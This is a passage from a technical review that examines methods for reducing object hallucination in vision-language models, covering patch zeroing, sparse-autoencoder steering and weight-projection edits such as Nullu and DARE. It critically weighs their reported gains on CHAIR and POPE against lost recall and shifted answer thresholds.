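Suppose the cake feature has an activation of 12 in the clean image and 5 in the noisy one. With λ = 1, the method raises it to 19. A false fork feature at 6 in the clean image and 8 in the noisy one drops to 4, as intended. But if noise lowers the fork feature from 6 to 1, the method raises it to 11. The method therefore helps only when noise weakens true features more than false ones. This may often happen when a false feature responds to the general look of a dining scene, which is still recognisable in a noisy image. It is less likely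 when the feature responds to a small shadow that resembles a fork.

The method raised accuracy on the random POPE questions by about three points. Part of this gain could come from clearer evidence for objects that are present, so it doesn't confirm the explanation of false objects.

### A few patches that carry the apple

In *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025), Che, Liu and colleagues looked for the false object in particular patches without using an autoencoder. In their example, LLaVA-1.5 described a fruit stand with bananas and kiwis as having apples and oranges. The researchers found the 14 of 576 image positions that the words "apple" and "orange" attended to most, and replaced their vectors with zeros before the language model processed them. The new description no longer mentioned apples or oranges, and now included the kiwis. Zeroing only three of the positions, all on a papaya,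 had the same effect.

In a repeat of the test on 200 COCO images that reliably caused hallucinations, zeroing the five most attended positions for each false object removed 74% of these objects. Zeroing eight positions removed about 80% of the false objects and only about 10% of the real ones. The zeroing test on autoencoder features lacked this comparison with real objects.

But size may explain part of the difference. A real table can cover a hundred patches, so erasing eight leaves most of it, while a false apple may depend on three. The few real objects that disappeared were mostly small or near the edge of the picture, which fits this explanation. False objects probably also start with lower confidence, so any disturbance removes them more easily. Replacing each of the five vectors with one from a neighbouring patch still removed 61% of the false objects. Comparing false objects with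 real ones of similar size and confidence would show how much of the effect is specific to hallucination.

EAZY, the method built on this finding, first zeroes the most attended positions for every object in the caption. It treats the objects that disappear as false and generates a final caption with only their positions zeroed. In LLaVA-1.5, this affects an average of nine positions per image. The share of captions that mention an object absent from the image fell from 49.6% to 38.8%.

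Che and colleagues also erased the same patches at other stages. The share was 39.0% when they erased the patches in the picture itself, 40.4% when they zeroed them in the encoder's output and 38.8% when they erased them at the language model's input. They conclude that the bias comes from the image and has little to do with the encoder or the connector. But erasing a patch of the picture also prevents every later part of the model from misreading it, so the share could be similar even if the encoder were at fault. The results show that the error depends on a few places in the picture, but not which part of the model misreads them.

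When Che and colleagues applied the logit lens to the three vectors on the papaya, it returned "apple" and "orange". The image positions come before the text, so their vectors contain nothing from the model's own caption. If they indicate an apple, it came from the encoder or connector, or the language model's early layers inferred it from the other patches of fruit.

Wang, Yang and colleagues found that the patches behind hallucinated words usually don't decode to those words. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens misses some of the positions that matter. A misleading patch may also only roughly resemble the false object, and the language model may then supply the specific word.

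Not all false objects depend on a few patches. When Wang, Yang and colleagues masked patches, the model still reported the false object in about a third of cases. In those cases, its attention moved to other parts of the picture, where the vectors decoded to objects that were really present. A language prior more naturally explains these cases, although an encoder trained to associate kitchens with microwaves might spread a weak microwave signal over many patches, which would be hard to detect with masking or the logit lens.

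### Overconfident image vectors

Another account places the fault where the connector turns the encoder's output into vectors for the language model. Bai, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Adaptively Constraining Information Flow*, averaged all of an image's vectors after the connector. They took the inner product of this average with the vector of every word in the vocabulary and turned the results into probabilities $p_i$. The entropy of these probabilities is

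$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Low entropy means that the image vectors match very few words. Bai and colleagues call this overconfidence and argue that it comes from irrelevant visual features. Their method, AdaVIB, retrains only the connector. During training, it adds random noise to the connector's output and penalizes the amount of information that passes through, with a heavier penalty for images with low entropy. In MiniGPT-4, the average entropy was 0.64 after ordinary retraining of the connector and 1.30 with AdaVIB. Assuming natural logarithms, these values are equivalent to an even spread over about two words and about four, so the matches are highly concentrated in both versions.

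The evidence that low entropy causes hallucination is weak. The comparison covers only images for which the model hallucinated. Without the same figures for correct captions, we can't tell whether high similarity is a sign of error or just common. Ordinary retraining also made the entropy fall sharply, which should have increased hallucination, but the share of MiniGPT-4's captions that mentioned an absent object dropped from 27.1% to 19.3%.

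For LLaVA-1.5, ordinary retraining lowered the share from 47.8% to 26.7%, and AdaVIB lowered it to 18.4%. Dropout, a standard technique that sets random coordinates to zero during training, lowered it to 22.7% when applied to the connector's output. Most of the improvement therefore came from retraining on 5,000 examples, and dropout added about half as much further improvement as AdaVIB. The results support using some form of noise in training, but they don't establish that overconfidence is the cause. The entropy comes from an average over the whole image, so it can't show whether any particular vector contained a false fork.

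### Testing the parts separately

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested the encoder, the connector and the language model one at a time. To test the language model, they replaced the image with a written list of the objects in it. To test CLIP, they gave it one sentence naming a real object and one naming an absent object and checked how well it matched each to the image. They also retrained CLIP on captions that GPT-4 had altered by adding absent objects or removing real ones, to teach it to tell these captions from accurate ones.

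| System (7 billion parameters, except CLIP alone) | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 with the image | 87.4% | 86.6% | 85.1% |
| Its language model with a list of objects | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| CLIP alone | 83.3% | 87.3% | 86.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 with retrained CLIP | 87.8% | 87.3% | 85.9% |

Jing and colleagues conclude from the second row that the encoder or the connector is the main cause of hallucination. But a list of objects makes the question very easy, because the model only has to check whether the word "fork" is on it. A language prior does most harm when the evidence is weak. Suppose a laid table leads the language model to expect a fork at odds of 4 to 1. If a list without forks counts 1,000 to 1 against one, the odds fall to 1 to 250 and the model answers no. If a blurred patch counts only 2 to 1 against one, the same prior leaves the odds at 2 to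 1 in favour, and the model answers yes. The test shows that the language model can use clear evidence, and that clearer visual evidence would prevent many errors.

The language model also did worse on harder questions. On questions about relations between objects, such as whether a dog is standing on a table, the 7-billion-parameter language model answered 63.2% correctly from a written description and 67.6% correctly with the image.

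CLIP's errors are similarly hard to interpret. To match a picture with text, CLIP condenses the picture into a single vector, while LLaVA receives one vector for each patch. A small fork may be missing from the single vector but clear in one of the patch vectors. This would also explain why LLaVA can answer the random questions more accurately than its encoder.

The connector lost very little information. A simple classifier trained on the vectors before the connector recognised 72.0% of ImageNet pictures, and one trained on the vectors after it recognised 70.8%. But the vectors after the connector were almost perpendicular to the word vectors of matching captions, with a cosine similarity of 0.03 to 0.06. Jing and colleagues suspected that this poor alignment causes hallucination. The low similarity is compatible with Bai and colleagues' finding that image vectors match a few words too strongly,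 because cosine similarity ignores vector length and the inner product does not. A long vector can have a much larger inner product with one word than with the others, even if it is nearly perpendicular to all of them. When Jing and colleagues trained the connector to align the two kinds of vector, accuracy rose by about one point at best on the random questions and fell slightly on the adversarial ones.

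Retraining CLIP gave gains of 0.4 to 0.7 points on COCO images and up to 1.6 points on images from another collection, NoCaps. We might expect larger gains if the encoder were the main source of false objects, though the retraining may have improved it only slightly. Jing and colleagues also trained LLaVA to describe what is inside boxes drawn on the image, without changing the encoder. That gave somewhat smaller gains on COCO and larger ones on NoCaps, up to 2.3 points. LLaVA could therefore avoid at least some of the errors using the image vectors that the encoder already produced.

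## Is a learned direction a better target than a single neuron?

Zeroing or doubling the 900 neurons that Kim and colleagues selected changed few answers, possibly because the model spreads the relevant information over many more neurons. Several research groups therefore target a direction instead, which is a fixed combination of the coordinates of the vector that passes between the language model's layers.

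### A direction between two neurons

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and their output directions are the two axes of a plane. Training has placed "fork" along (0.8, 0.6) and "plate" along (−0.6, 0.8), so each concept involves both neurons. The photograph shows a plate and no fork, but the layer represents both with strength 5:

$$5\,(0.8,\ 0.6) + 5\,(-0.6,\ 0.8) = (1,\ 7)$$

Neuron 1 has an activation of 1, and neuron 2 has an activation of 7. A concept's strength is the inner product of the output with the concept's direction.

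| Change | Output | Fork | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 7) | 5 | 5 |
| Neuron 1 set to zero | (0, 7) | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Neuron 2 set to zero | (1, 0) | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Fork direction removed | (−3, 4) | 0 | 5 |

Silencing neuron 1 leaves most of the fork signal in place, and silencing neuron 2 removes the plate signal along with the fork signal. Subtracting the output's component along the fork direction removes only the fork signal.

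Removing the direction works better in the example because "plate" is exactly perpendicular to "fork". The concepts in a real model can't all be perpendicular, and "knife" may well overlap with "fork". If another concept's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the one removed, that concept loses 0.6², or 36%, of its strength. The example also assumes that we already know the fork direction. In practice, researchers have to estimate it from data, and most of the doubts about these methods concern that step.

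### Steering with two features

Hua, He and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LVLMs via Sparse Autoencoder for Hallucination Mitigation*, took their directions from a sparse autoencoder that another group had trained on layer 25 of LLaVA-NeXT, an 8-billion-parameter model. It works like the one for the image encoder, but the vectors come from the language model. The researchers had LLaVA-NeXT caption 4,000 COCO images and collected its vectors at object words, with equal numbers of real and false objects from each image. This gave 1,784 vectors. For each feature $j$ they compared how often it was active:

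$$s_j = f_j^{\text{false}} - f_j^{\text{real}}$$

where $f_j^{\text{false}}$ is the share of false objects at which the feature is active, and $f_j^{\text{real}}$ the share of real ones. The feature with the highest score became the "hallucinatory" feature and the one with the lowest score the "faithful" feature.

On held-out vectors, a simple classifier was right 66.7% of the time using the hallucinatory feature, 69.5% using the faithful feature, and 73.0% using both. Guessing would give 50%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 174 vectors, so the second feature added only a handful of correct answers. Randomly chosen features did no better than guessing, but most of them are inactive at any given word.

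The features may also reflect an object's position in the caption rather than hallucination, since false objects tend to come late. If the positions of real and false objects followed two bell curves of equal width, Chen and colleagues' figure for LLaVA-1.5 would mean that position alone classifies about 75% of objects correctly, slightly more than the two features together. LLaVA-NeXT may differ, but a feature that only becomes more active as the caption gets longer could have ranked highest in this selection. Comparing real and false objects at the same position would test for this.

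To steer the model, Hua and colleagues add the faithful direction $d_f$ to the vectors at the image positions and subtract the hallucinatory direction $d_h$ at the words the model has written:

$$x \leftarrow x + \gamma\,\frac{\|x\|}{\|d_f\|}\,d_f \qquad\text{(image)}$$

$$x \leftarrow x - \gamma\,\frac{\|x\|}{\|d_h\|}\,d_h \qquad\text{(written words)}$$

With γ = 0.6, the setting for LLaVA-NeXT, the change is 60% as long as the vector itself, whether or not the feature is active. If a vector of length 10 has a component of 1 along the hallucinatory direction, steering changes that component to −5, while suppressing the feature would bring it to about 0. The method is therefore a constant push away from one direction and towards another.

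The push lowered the share of captions that mentioned an absent object from 29.6% to 25.2% in LLaVA-NeXT, from 49.4% to 41.1% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 45.4% to 38.5% in InstructBLIP, without making the captions much shorter. Reversing both signs increased hallucination in all three models.

The results for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP are puzzling, though, because there is no reason to expect separately trained networks to use the same coordinates for the same concept. Hua and colleagues took the directions from layer 25 of LLaVA-NeXT and applied them in layer 31 of one model and layer 8 of the other. They interpret the result as a sign that the directions generalise, but a large shift in some unrelated direction might also reduce hallucination. They tested random features only as classifiers. Steering with random directions of the same length would show whether the effect depends on these two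 directions.

With stronger pushes, CHAIR can improve while the model breaks down. At γ = 0.6, only 0.76% of InstructBLIP's captions contained an absent object, but the captions were almost four times as long as normal and 22% of the objects they mentioned were absent. If each caption with an absent object named only one, the 500 captions mentioned fewer than 20 objects in total.

### Projecting the weights

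*Nullu* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) changes the model's weights once, so the edited model runs at its original speed. The method uses images that each have two captions, an accurate one and one in which GPT-3.5 replaced real objects with plausible but false ones. It runs the model on both captions and, at each layer, averages the model's vectors over all the words. It then subtracts the accurate caption's average from the altered caption's to get one difference per pair, and these differences form the rows of a matrix $E$.

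Singular value decomposition then finds the main directions in these rows. The first, $v_1$, is the unit vector $v$ that maximizes $\|Ev\|$, the combined size of the differences along $v$. Each later direction does the same among the directions perpendicular to all earlier ones. If two pairs gave the differences (4, 3) and (8, 6), the first direction would be (0.8, 0.6), the fork direction from the earlier example. For LLaVA-1.5, the researchers kept four directions per layer as the columns of a matrix $V$ and edited the feed-forward layers in the second half of the language model.

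Papers on this method differ on whether the projection applies to the vector that enters the feed-forward layer or to the layer's output. For the output it is

$$W_{\text{out}} \leftarrow W_{\text{out}}\,(I - VV^{\top})$$

Removing a single direction $v$ changes every neuron's output direction $w_i$ to $w_i - (w_i \cdot v)\,v$. In the two-neuron example, neuron 1's output direction changes from (1, 0) to (0.36, −0.48) and neuron 2's from (0, 1) to (−0.48, 0.64). With activations of 1 and 7, their outputs now add up to (−3, 4), which is the plate alone. The edit removes each neuron's contribution along $v$ without silencing any neuron.

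The direction can still reach the output because attention and the unedited layers may add to it. The projection also removes both positive and negative contributions along the direction, so if a feed-forward layer was suppressing "fork" because the photograph shows none, the edit removes that suppression too.

Nullu lowered the share of captions that mention an absent object from 19.5% to 15.2% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 30.1% to 21.4% in MiniGPT-4. Captions were limited to 64 tokens, and both comparisons used beam search, which keeps several candidate texts during generation.

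### What do Nullu's directions represent?

When Yang, Zheng and colleagues passed the directions through the output layer, as in the logit lens, the top words included "background", "nearby", "left", "position" and "another", and hardly any named objects. This is expected, because each pair involves different objects and the decomposition picks out what many pairs have in common. Captions use such words to introduce minor details ("in the background there is another person"), and false objects often occur in those details. The edit may therefore work partly by making the model less likely to add such details.

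Yang, Zheng and colleagues interpret the directions as a language prior, because similar words became frequent in captions of distorted images. Their interpretation is compatible with this explanation, but neither identifies a direction specific to false objects. The model also did not write either caption. Its vectors at "fork" and at "plate" would differ even without an image, because the words differ. A useful comparison would pair each photograph with two accurate captions that mention different objects. If the directions from those pairs reduced hallucination as much, the original directions would have little to do with whether a caption is true.

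The researchers also tested whether the directions represent hallucination. They took 100 images for which the edit had removed a false object and subtracted the edited model's vectors from the original model's. The differences lay along the chosen directions about ten times as much as random vectors did. But the edit works by removing those directions, so the differences would lie along them whatever the directions represent.

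The effect of the number of directions is harder to explain. With two directions removed per layer, 20.2% of LLaVA-1.5's captions contained an absent object, which is no better than the unedited model. Removing four lowered this to 15.2%, but removing eight gave 17.8%. Each larger set includes the smaller ones, so the benefit came from adding the third and fourth directions, although the first two account for more of the difference between accurate and altered captions. If the main part of that difference caused hallucination, removing the first one or two directions should have helped most. The researchers also chose four based on its results on this benchmark, so some of the benefit may be chance.

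### Weaker edits in some layers

Akl, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *HIME*, kept the basic method but varied the strength of the edit from layer to layer:

$$N^{(l)} = I - c_l\,VV^{\top}, \qquad 0 \le c_l \le 1$$

With $c_l$ = 0.3, a component of 5 along a removed direction falls to 3.5 instead of zero. To set $c_l$, the researchers made one histogram of each layer's attention weights on accurate captions and another on altered ones, then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. If the histograms differed a lot, they assumed the layer can tell the captions apart and edited it less. They also weighted the averages toward words that receive more attention.

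The assumption is questionable. A layer whose attention changes when "fork" replaces "plate" may be detecting a mismatch with the image, or it may be where the false word begins to affect what the model writes next. In the second case, the layer would need more editing. The paper's main text also describes the middle layers as the most robust, while its supplement describes them as the most susceptible.

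In the test used for Nullu, HIME lowered the share of captions that mention an absent object to 13.8% in LLaVA-1.5 and 16.8% in MiniGPT-4, compared with 15.2% and 21.4% for Nullu. The two methods scored almost the same in a third model, mPLUG-Owl2. HIME's abstract reports an average reduction of 61.8%, but the caption scores are 32% to 48% lower than with ordinary decoding. HIME also edits different layers and removes a different number of directions than Nullu, so the grading by layer may account for only part of its advantage.

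### Directions from a noisy image

Nullu and HIME both need pairs of accurate and altered captions. *VCE* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by running the model twice on the same prompt, once with the original image and once with a very noisy copy. Without a clear image, the model is expected to rely on its language prior, so the differences between the vectors from the two runs should show where that prior lies. The method, Visual Contrastive Editing, finds the main directions of these differences by singular value decomposition and projects the weights away from them, as Nullu does.

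Before averaging, the method weights each token by how much noise changes its score:

$$\Delta_t = \left|\,\text{score}_t(\text{noisy}) - \text{score}_t(\text{clean})\,\right|$$

Tokens whose scores change unusually much between the clean and noisy images get a weight of 1, and most others get 0.05. This seems to select the wrong tokens. If "cake" scores 8 with the clean image and 2 with the noisy one, the change of 6 gives it a high weight. If "fork" comes from the language prior, it scores about the same with either image and gets almost no weight. The main directions might therefore represent visual information from the clean image, and the projection would remove some of it.

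Huang and colleagues nevertheless report results close to Nullu's. Both tested LLaVA-1.5 with the same seven combinations of layers and number of directions, and the share of captions that mention an absent object never differed by more than 0.3 points. Repeated runs of Nullu alone vary by about 0.6 points. It would be surprising if altered captions and noisy images led to almost the same edit. Huang and colleagues also report identical scores on yes-or-no questions for two different baseline methods in all three models, so their figures need an independent rerun.

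### Directions from the model's own captions

Lee, Lee and Park (2026), in *DARE to Mitigate Hallucination*, object that Nullu finds its directions while the model processes text supplied by someone else, whereas hallucination happens while the model writes its own. When they fed the model captions with false objects, the correct word was often still among its five most likely choices. When they then applied a Nullu-style edit and let the model write freely, the gap between the scores of the false word and the correct one hardly changed in most cases. For example, if "fork" scores 6.0 and the correct word 5.5, narrowing the gap by 0.1 still leaves "fork" in the caption.

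The edit also reduced attention to the image by an average of 7.5% in the second half of the layers. This suggests that the directions overlap with visual information, but given Wang, Yang and colleagues' results on attention, the reduction isn't clearly harmful in itself.

DARE, the method Lee and colleagues propose, combines directions from three sources:

- **Supplied text:** the same kind of caption pairs as in Nullu.
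- **Free generation:** the change in the model's vector from one token to the next, $h_j - h_{j-1}$, over the last three steps up to a false object.
- **Images:** pairs from BEAF, the benchmark with digitally removed objects, in which the model processes the same text with both versions of a photograph.

The method projects the feed-forward output weights away from the first two sets of directions and the attention output weights away from the third. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5.

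| Directions removed | Captions with an absent object |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3% |
| Supplied text | 20.5% |
| Images | 17.8% |
| Free generation | 17.6% |
| Supplied text and free generation | 15.8% |
| Free generation and images | 15.6% |
| All three | 14.9% |

Directions from the model's own captions did better than directions from supplied text, which supports the objection. Adding supplied text to an edit that already included the other two sources lowered the share by only 0.7 points, less than the variation between runs.

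However, the free-generation directions are found without comparing hallucinated objects with real ones. The model may write "a knife and a" just before a hallucinated "fork", but the same steps also precede real objects. The decomposition finds the largest changes in these steps, so the directions may represent what happens before any object word. Removing them could then lower CHAIR by making the model name fewer objects of every kind. The caption results don't include recall, which would show whether the model also names fewer real objects. Subtracting the average change before real objects would be a simple correction.

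When Lee and colleagues moved the edit from the second half of the model to the first eight layers, the share of captions mentioning an absent object rose only from 15.1% to 17.4%. The edit reduced this share less in newer models, from 36.4% to 33.2% in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 33.4% to 30.9% in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

### Removing one named object

The directions so far are meant to represent hallucination in general. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, instead removed the direction of one particular object from one particular image. They passed the object's name through the language model to get a text vector $t$, and then changed the vector $k$ at each image position:

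$$k \leftarrow k - \alpha\,\frac{k \cdot t}{\|t\|^2}\,t \qquad \text{if } k \cdot t > 0$$

The condition leaves unchanged any position whose vector already points away from the object. With α = 1, the edit is an ordinary projection. For LLaVA-1.5, the researchers used α = 3.5, which reverses and enlarges the component along the object's direction, for example from 2 to −5.

When the researchers removed each object's direction separately, 86% of false objects disappeared from LLaVA-1.5's captions, compared with 7% of real ones. For InstructBLIP, the figures were 83% and 16%. Real objects may survive more often because the image vectors represent them more strongly, which is consistent with the higher probabilities the logit lens gave them.

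When the researchers removed the directions of the false objects, the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 51.1% to 35.5%. Removing the directions of all the real objects a caption mentioned left the share about the same, at 52.4%. This second test also works as a control, because a general disturbance of the image vectors would have removed false objects in both cases. The effect therefore seems to depend on removing the right object's direction. The evidence that the directions are the right ones is weaker for all of the weight edits.

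Jiang and colleagues used COCO's annotations to identify hallucinated objects. Outside a benchmark, the method needs a detector to find them, and if the detector wrongly flags a real fork, the model may leave the fork out.

### One edit for every photograph

Editing the weights to suppress a fork direction has a different problem, because the edit applies to every photograph, including those that show a fork. In a bedroom example from Akl and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 described a chair and a couch that weren't there. Nullu removed the false chair but also the real bed. A weaker edit may do less damage, but it still can't distinguish a photograph with a fork from one without. Only the activations for that photograph contain this information, which is why Jiang and colleagues' edit can be more selective.

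The two-neuron example shows why a direction can be a better target than a neuron, but none of the weight-editing studies tests this in a real model. Researchers could use the same caption pairs to select a direction and a set of neurons, with random directions as a control. They would adjust the strength of each edit until they all changed the model's predictions on accurate captions by the same amount. If the chosen direction then removed more false objects than the neurons did, that would favour editing directions over individual neurons. If the random directions did as well as the chosen one, the benefit would come from disturbing the model rather than from finding where it represents hallucinations.

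## Does suppression cost the model correct detail?

When Nullu removed a hallucinated chair from LLaVA-1.5's description of a bedroom, it also removed a correct mention of the bed. Neither CHAIR score measures this loss.

Suppose a model names 100 objects across a set of images, 15 of them false. It then leaves out the 20 it is least sure of, 12 real and 8 false. $\text{CHAIR}_i$ falls from 15% to 7/80, or about 9%, although the model detects nothing new and has lost more real objects than false ones. A model can do the same on yes-or-no questions by answering "no" whenever the evidence is weak.

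This kind of caution is useful when a false report does more harm than an omission. But a developer can get it without changing any neurons, by deleting object words that the model gave a low probability or by raising the probability required for a "yes". A neuron intervention improves on these methods only if it removes more false objects for the same number of real objects lost.

### What captions lose

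For captions, Guo and colleagues report recall and length as well as hallucination. They compared FADE with several other methods, including PAI, which strengthens attention to the image, and VISTA, which steers the model's vectors along directions computed from contrasting images. The table shows their results for LLaVA-1.5 alongside those of the other interventions. The last two rows come from Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2026). *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation* introduces their weight edit, MPD, and compares it with Nullu. A dash means the results don't include that figure.

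| Method | Benchmark | Captions with an absent object | Recall or coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FADE | CHAIR | 49.8% → 46.6% | 80.6% → 78.7% | 101.2 → 98.6 |
| PAI | CHAIR | 49.8% → 35.6% | 80.6% → 74.8% | 101.2 → 107.6 |
| VISTA | CHAIR | 49.8% → 19.2% | 80.6% → 62.6% | 101.2 → 86.2 |
| Visual-absence detector | CHAIR | 60.0% → 58.6% | – | 100.3 → 100.2 |
| Feature steering | CHAIR | 49.4% → 41.1% | – | 83.0 → 82.3 |
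| Contrastive Neuron Steering | CHAIR | 55.1% → 51.2% | – | – |
| Contrastive Neuron Steering | AMBER | 36.4% → 34.7% | 51.0% → 52.4% | – |
| Nullu | AMBER | 26.4% → 26.3% | 50.5% → 49.0% | – |
| MPD | AMBER | 26.4% → 25.1% | 50.5% → 51.2% | – |

FADE, PAI and VISTA all lower recall. For each point of recall lost, FADE removes about 1.7 points of hallucination (3.2/1.9), PAI about 2.4 (14.2/5.8) and VISTA about 1.7 (30.6/18.0). By this measure FADE and VISTA are about equally selective, but FADE has a smaller effect on both hallucination and recall.

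PAI's captions are 6% longer than the unmodified model's but mention fewer of the objects in the image, so caption length is a poor substitute for measuring recall.

### Why the ratio is only a rough guide

The ratio compares different units. One point of hallucination is one caption in a hundred, while one point of recall is one annotated object in a hundred. If each image has three annotated objects, losing one point of recall means that every hundred captions omit three more real objects.

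The published scores allow a rough conversion into objects. Let $R$ be recall and $c$ the value of $\text{CHAIR}_i$. If the model repeats real and false objects equally often, the number of false objects for every 100 annotated ones is

$$100 \cdot R \cdot \frac{c}{1-c}$$

For the unmodified model, $R$ is 0.806 and $c$ is 0.148, which gives 14.0 false objects alongside 80.6 real ones. PAI removes roughly as many false objects (5.9) as it loses real ones (5.8). FADE and VISTA each lose more real objects than they remove false ones. FADE removes about 1.1 false objects and loses 1.9 real ones, while VISTA removes 9.6 and loses 18.0.

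All three methods are still more selective than random deletion. Deleting objects at random until 18.0 real ones were gone would remove only about 3.1 false ones, a third of what VISTA removes. But random deletion is easy to beat, because false objects tend to come late in a caption and probably have lower confidence. Ending captions early or dropping low-confidence objects might do as well as these methods, but Guo and colleagues didn't test either.

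A mild method should also have a better ratio than a drastic one, because it mostly removes the least certain objects, and removing those should lose the least correct detail. FADE is the mildest of the three, so its ratio of 1.7 is less impressive than VISTA's.

Finally, small differences are noisy. FADE's 3.2 points correspond to 16 captions out of 500. When Guo and colleagues removed only 10% to 40% of the same layer's output, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object rose to between 50.4% and 51.6%, and recall fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points. If weak suppression can worsen the score by almost two points, a ratio based on a three-point gain can't be precise.

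On InstructBLIP, FADE reduced the share of captions with an absent object from 63.4% to 49.2%, while recall fell only from 73.7% to 72.9%, a ratio of almost 18 between the two drops. The share of mentioned objects that were absent fell from 38.5% to 14.0% with FADE but stayed near 40% with every other method. However, Hua and colleagues measured this share at 13.1% for the unmodified InstructBLIP, and Lyu and colleagues at 17.6%. FADE may therefore have corrected something unusual in the 38.5% baseline, such as captions that repeat the same false object many times.

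### Moving along the same curve

Guo and colleagues' search for the best layer suggests that much of FADE's effect on captions comes from changing how many objects the model names. They removed the feed-forward output of each layer from 10 to 21 in turn. Removing layer 11's output raised recall to 83.2% and the share of captions that mention an absent object to 58.0%. Removing layer 20's output lowered recall to 78.7% and that share to 46.6%.

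Across the 12 layers, hallucination and recall have a correlation of about 0.8. On a line fitted to these scores, hallucination rises by about 2.3 points for each point of recall, which is within the range of the ratios for FADE, PAI and VISTA. If removing layer 20 had weakened a language prior while leaving visual evidence intact, its hallucination score should be well below the line. It is only about 2.4 points below, and the scores for layers 10 and 21 are slightly further below.

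Choosing a setting only by its hallucination score can also reduce recall for little benefit. Without suppression, 57.8% of mPLUG-Owl2's captions mentioned an absent object. Guo and colleagues chose to remove 60% of layer 20's output, which lowered that share to 55.0% but reduced recall by 2.3 points. Removing half of layer 19's output lowered the share to 55.4% and reduced recall by only 0.6 points.

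### Captions without a recall score

The feature steering results include caption length but not recall. Length hardly changed in LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-1.5, and InstructBLIP's captions became about 11% longer. Shorter captions therefore don't explain the drop in hallucination, but the models may have written more about fewer objects, as LLaVA-1.5 did with PAI.

The two CHAIR scores aren't enough to determine whether steering removes correct detail. If hallucinated captions contained the same average number of false objects before and after steering, the number of objects mentioned would be proportional to $\text{CHAIR}_s/\text{CHAIR}_i$. Under this assumption, LLaVA-1.5 mentions about 2% fewer objects with feature steering. But the same calculation for PAI gives 8% more objects, even though recall fell by 7%.

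In one case, the CHAIR scores show a loss of correct detail. The visual-absence detector, which flags words as absent and makes the model replace them, shortened Qwen2-VL's captions from 252.5 to 228.2. The share of captions with an absent object fell from 49.2% to 47.2%, but the share of mentioned objects that were absent rose from 22.6% to 23.7%. Kim and colleagues attribute the rise to the shorter captions and point out that the number of false objects fell. If that number fell while the share rose, the number of real objects mentioned must have fallen by a larger percentage.

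The detector did better in Gemma 3, where the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 51.8% to 43.6% with almost no change in caption length. Measuring recall would show whether the replacement words named objects that were in the image.

### A shift towards "no"

Kim and colleagues report accuracy on yes-or-no questions separately for present and absent objects, which makes the cost easier to see. In POPE's random setting, the detector raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on absent objects from 88.6% to 97.5% but lowered it on present ones from 90.7% to 78.7%. Overall accuracy fell from 89.7% to 88.1%.

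In the adversarial setting, accuracy on absent objects rose from 68.8% to 91.5%, and overall accuracy rose from 79.8% to 84.8%. The loss on present objects was about the same (90.7% to 78.2%), but the unmodified model had wrongly accepted far more absent objects, so suppression corrected more errors. The other five models show the same pattern. In the random setting, the drop in accuracy on present objects ranged from 7 points in Gemma 3 to 19 in mPLUG-Owl2.

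The detector's gain on SEED-Bench, a multiple-choice benchmark, depends heavily on the mix of questions. Kim and colleagues turned each option into its own yes-or-no question, such as whether a man's suit is black. Their scores imply that the correct answer is "no" for three of every four questions, so a model that always said "no" would score 75%. Averaged over the nine question types, the detector raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 47.2% to 55.9%, a gain of 8.7 points. If questions with the answers "yes" and "no" count equally, the gain is only about one point (63.2% to 64.2%).

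In an extreme case, InstructBLIP with the detector accepted only 3.6% of the correct options on questions about text in the image, down from 19.0% without it. It also rejected more of the wrong options, so its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 74.0%, which counts as an improvement in the published results.

### Better detection or a different threshold?

An intervention can make a model answer "no" more often and also improve its ability to tell present objects from absent ones. A standard statistical model of yes-or-no judgements helps to separate these effects. It assumes that the strength of the evidence follows one bell curve for present objects and another of equal width for absent ones, and that the answer is "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false "yes" answers but causes more present objects to be missed. If an intervention changes only the threshold,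 the distance between the curves stays the same, so the new rate of false "yes" answers predicts what share of present objects the model will still recognise.

The table applies this to LLaVA-1.5 in POPE's adversarial setting. The error rates for FADE and Contrastive Neuron Steering are calculated from accuracy and F1.

| Method | Absent objects accepted | Present objects recognised | Recognised if only the threshold had moved |
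|---|---|---|---|
| Visual-absence detector | 31.2% → 8.5% | 90.7% → 78.2% | 67% |
| FADE | 9.2% → 10.9% | 79.4% → 81.3% | 82% |
| Contrastive Neuron Steering | 35.2% → 33.6% | 86.9% → 91.9% | 86% |

The detector recognises 11 points more than would be expected from a stricter threshold, so it does seem to add information in this set-up. The exact figure depends on the assumed bell curves.

FADE, by contrast, makes LLaVA-1.5 say "yes" more often. The model recognises more present objects but also accepts more absent ones, as would happen with a lower threshold for answering "yes". The same shift appears in the random and popular settings, and in the adversarial questions on the other two image collections. On A-OKVQA, the share of absent objects accepted rises from about 27% to 31%. FADE's small gain in F1 therefore doesn't come from fewer hallucinated objects. If the feed-forward layer had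 been overriding visual evidence with false objects, weakening it should have reduced false "yes" answers.

The unmodified model's results differ between papers by more than most interventions change them. It accepted 9% of absent objects as present in Guo and colleagues' tests and 31% in Kim and colleagues'. Differences in the prompt or in how the model chooses its words probably explain the gap.

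Guo and colleagues' unmodified model also performs about as well as Kim and colleagues' detector. It recognises 79.4% of present objects and accepts 9.2% of absent ones, while the detector recognises 78.2% and accepts 8.5%. The results are similarly close in the random and popular settings. A different prompt might therefore have worked as well as the detector, without any need to read neurons.

### Fewer errors and more objects

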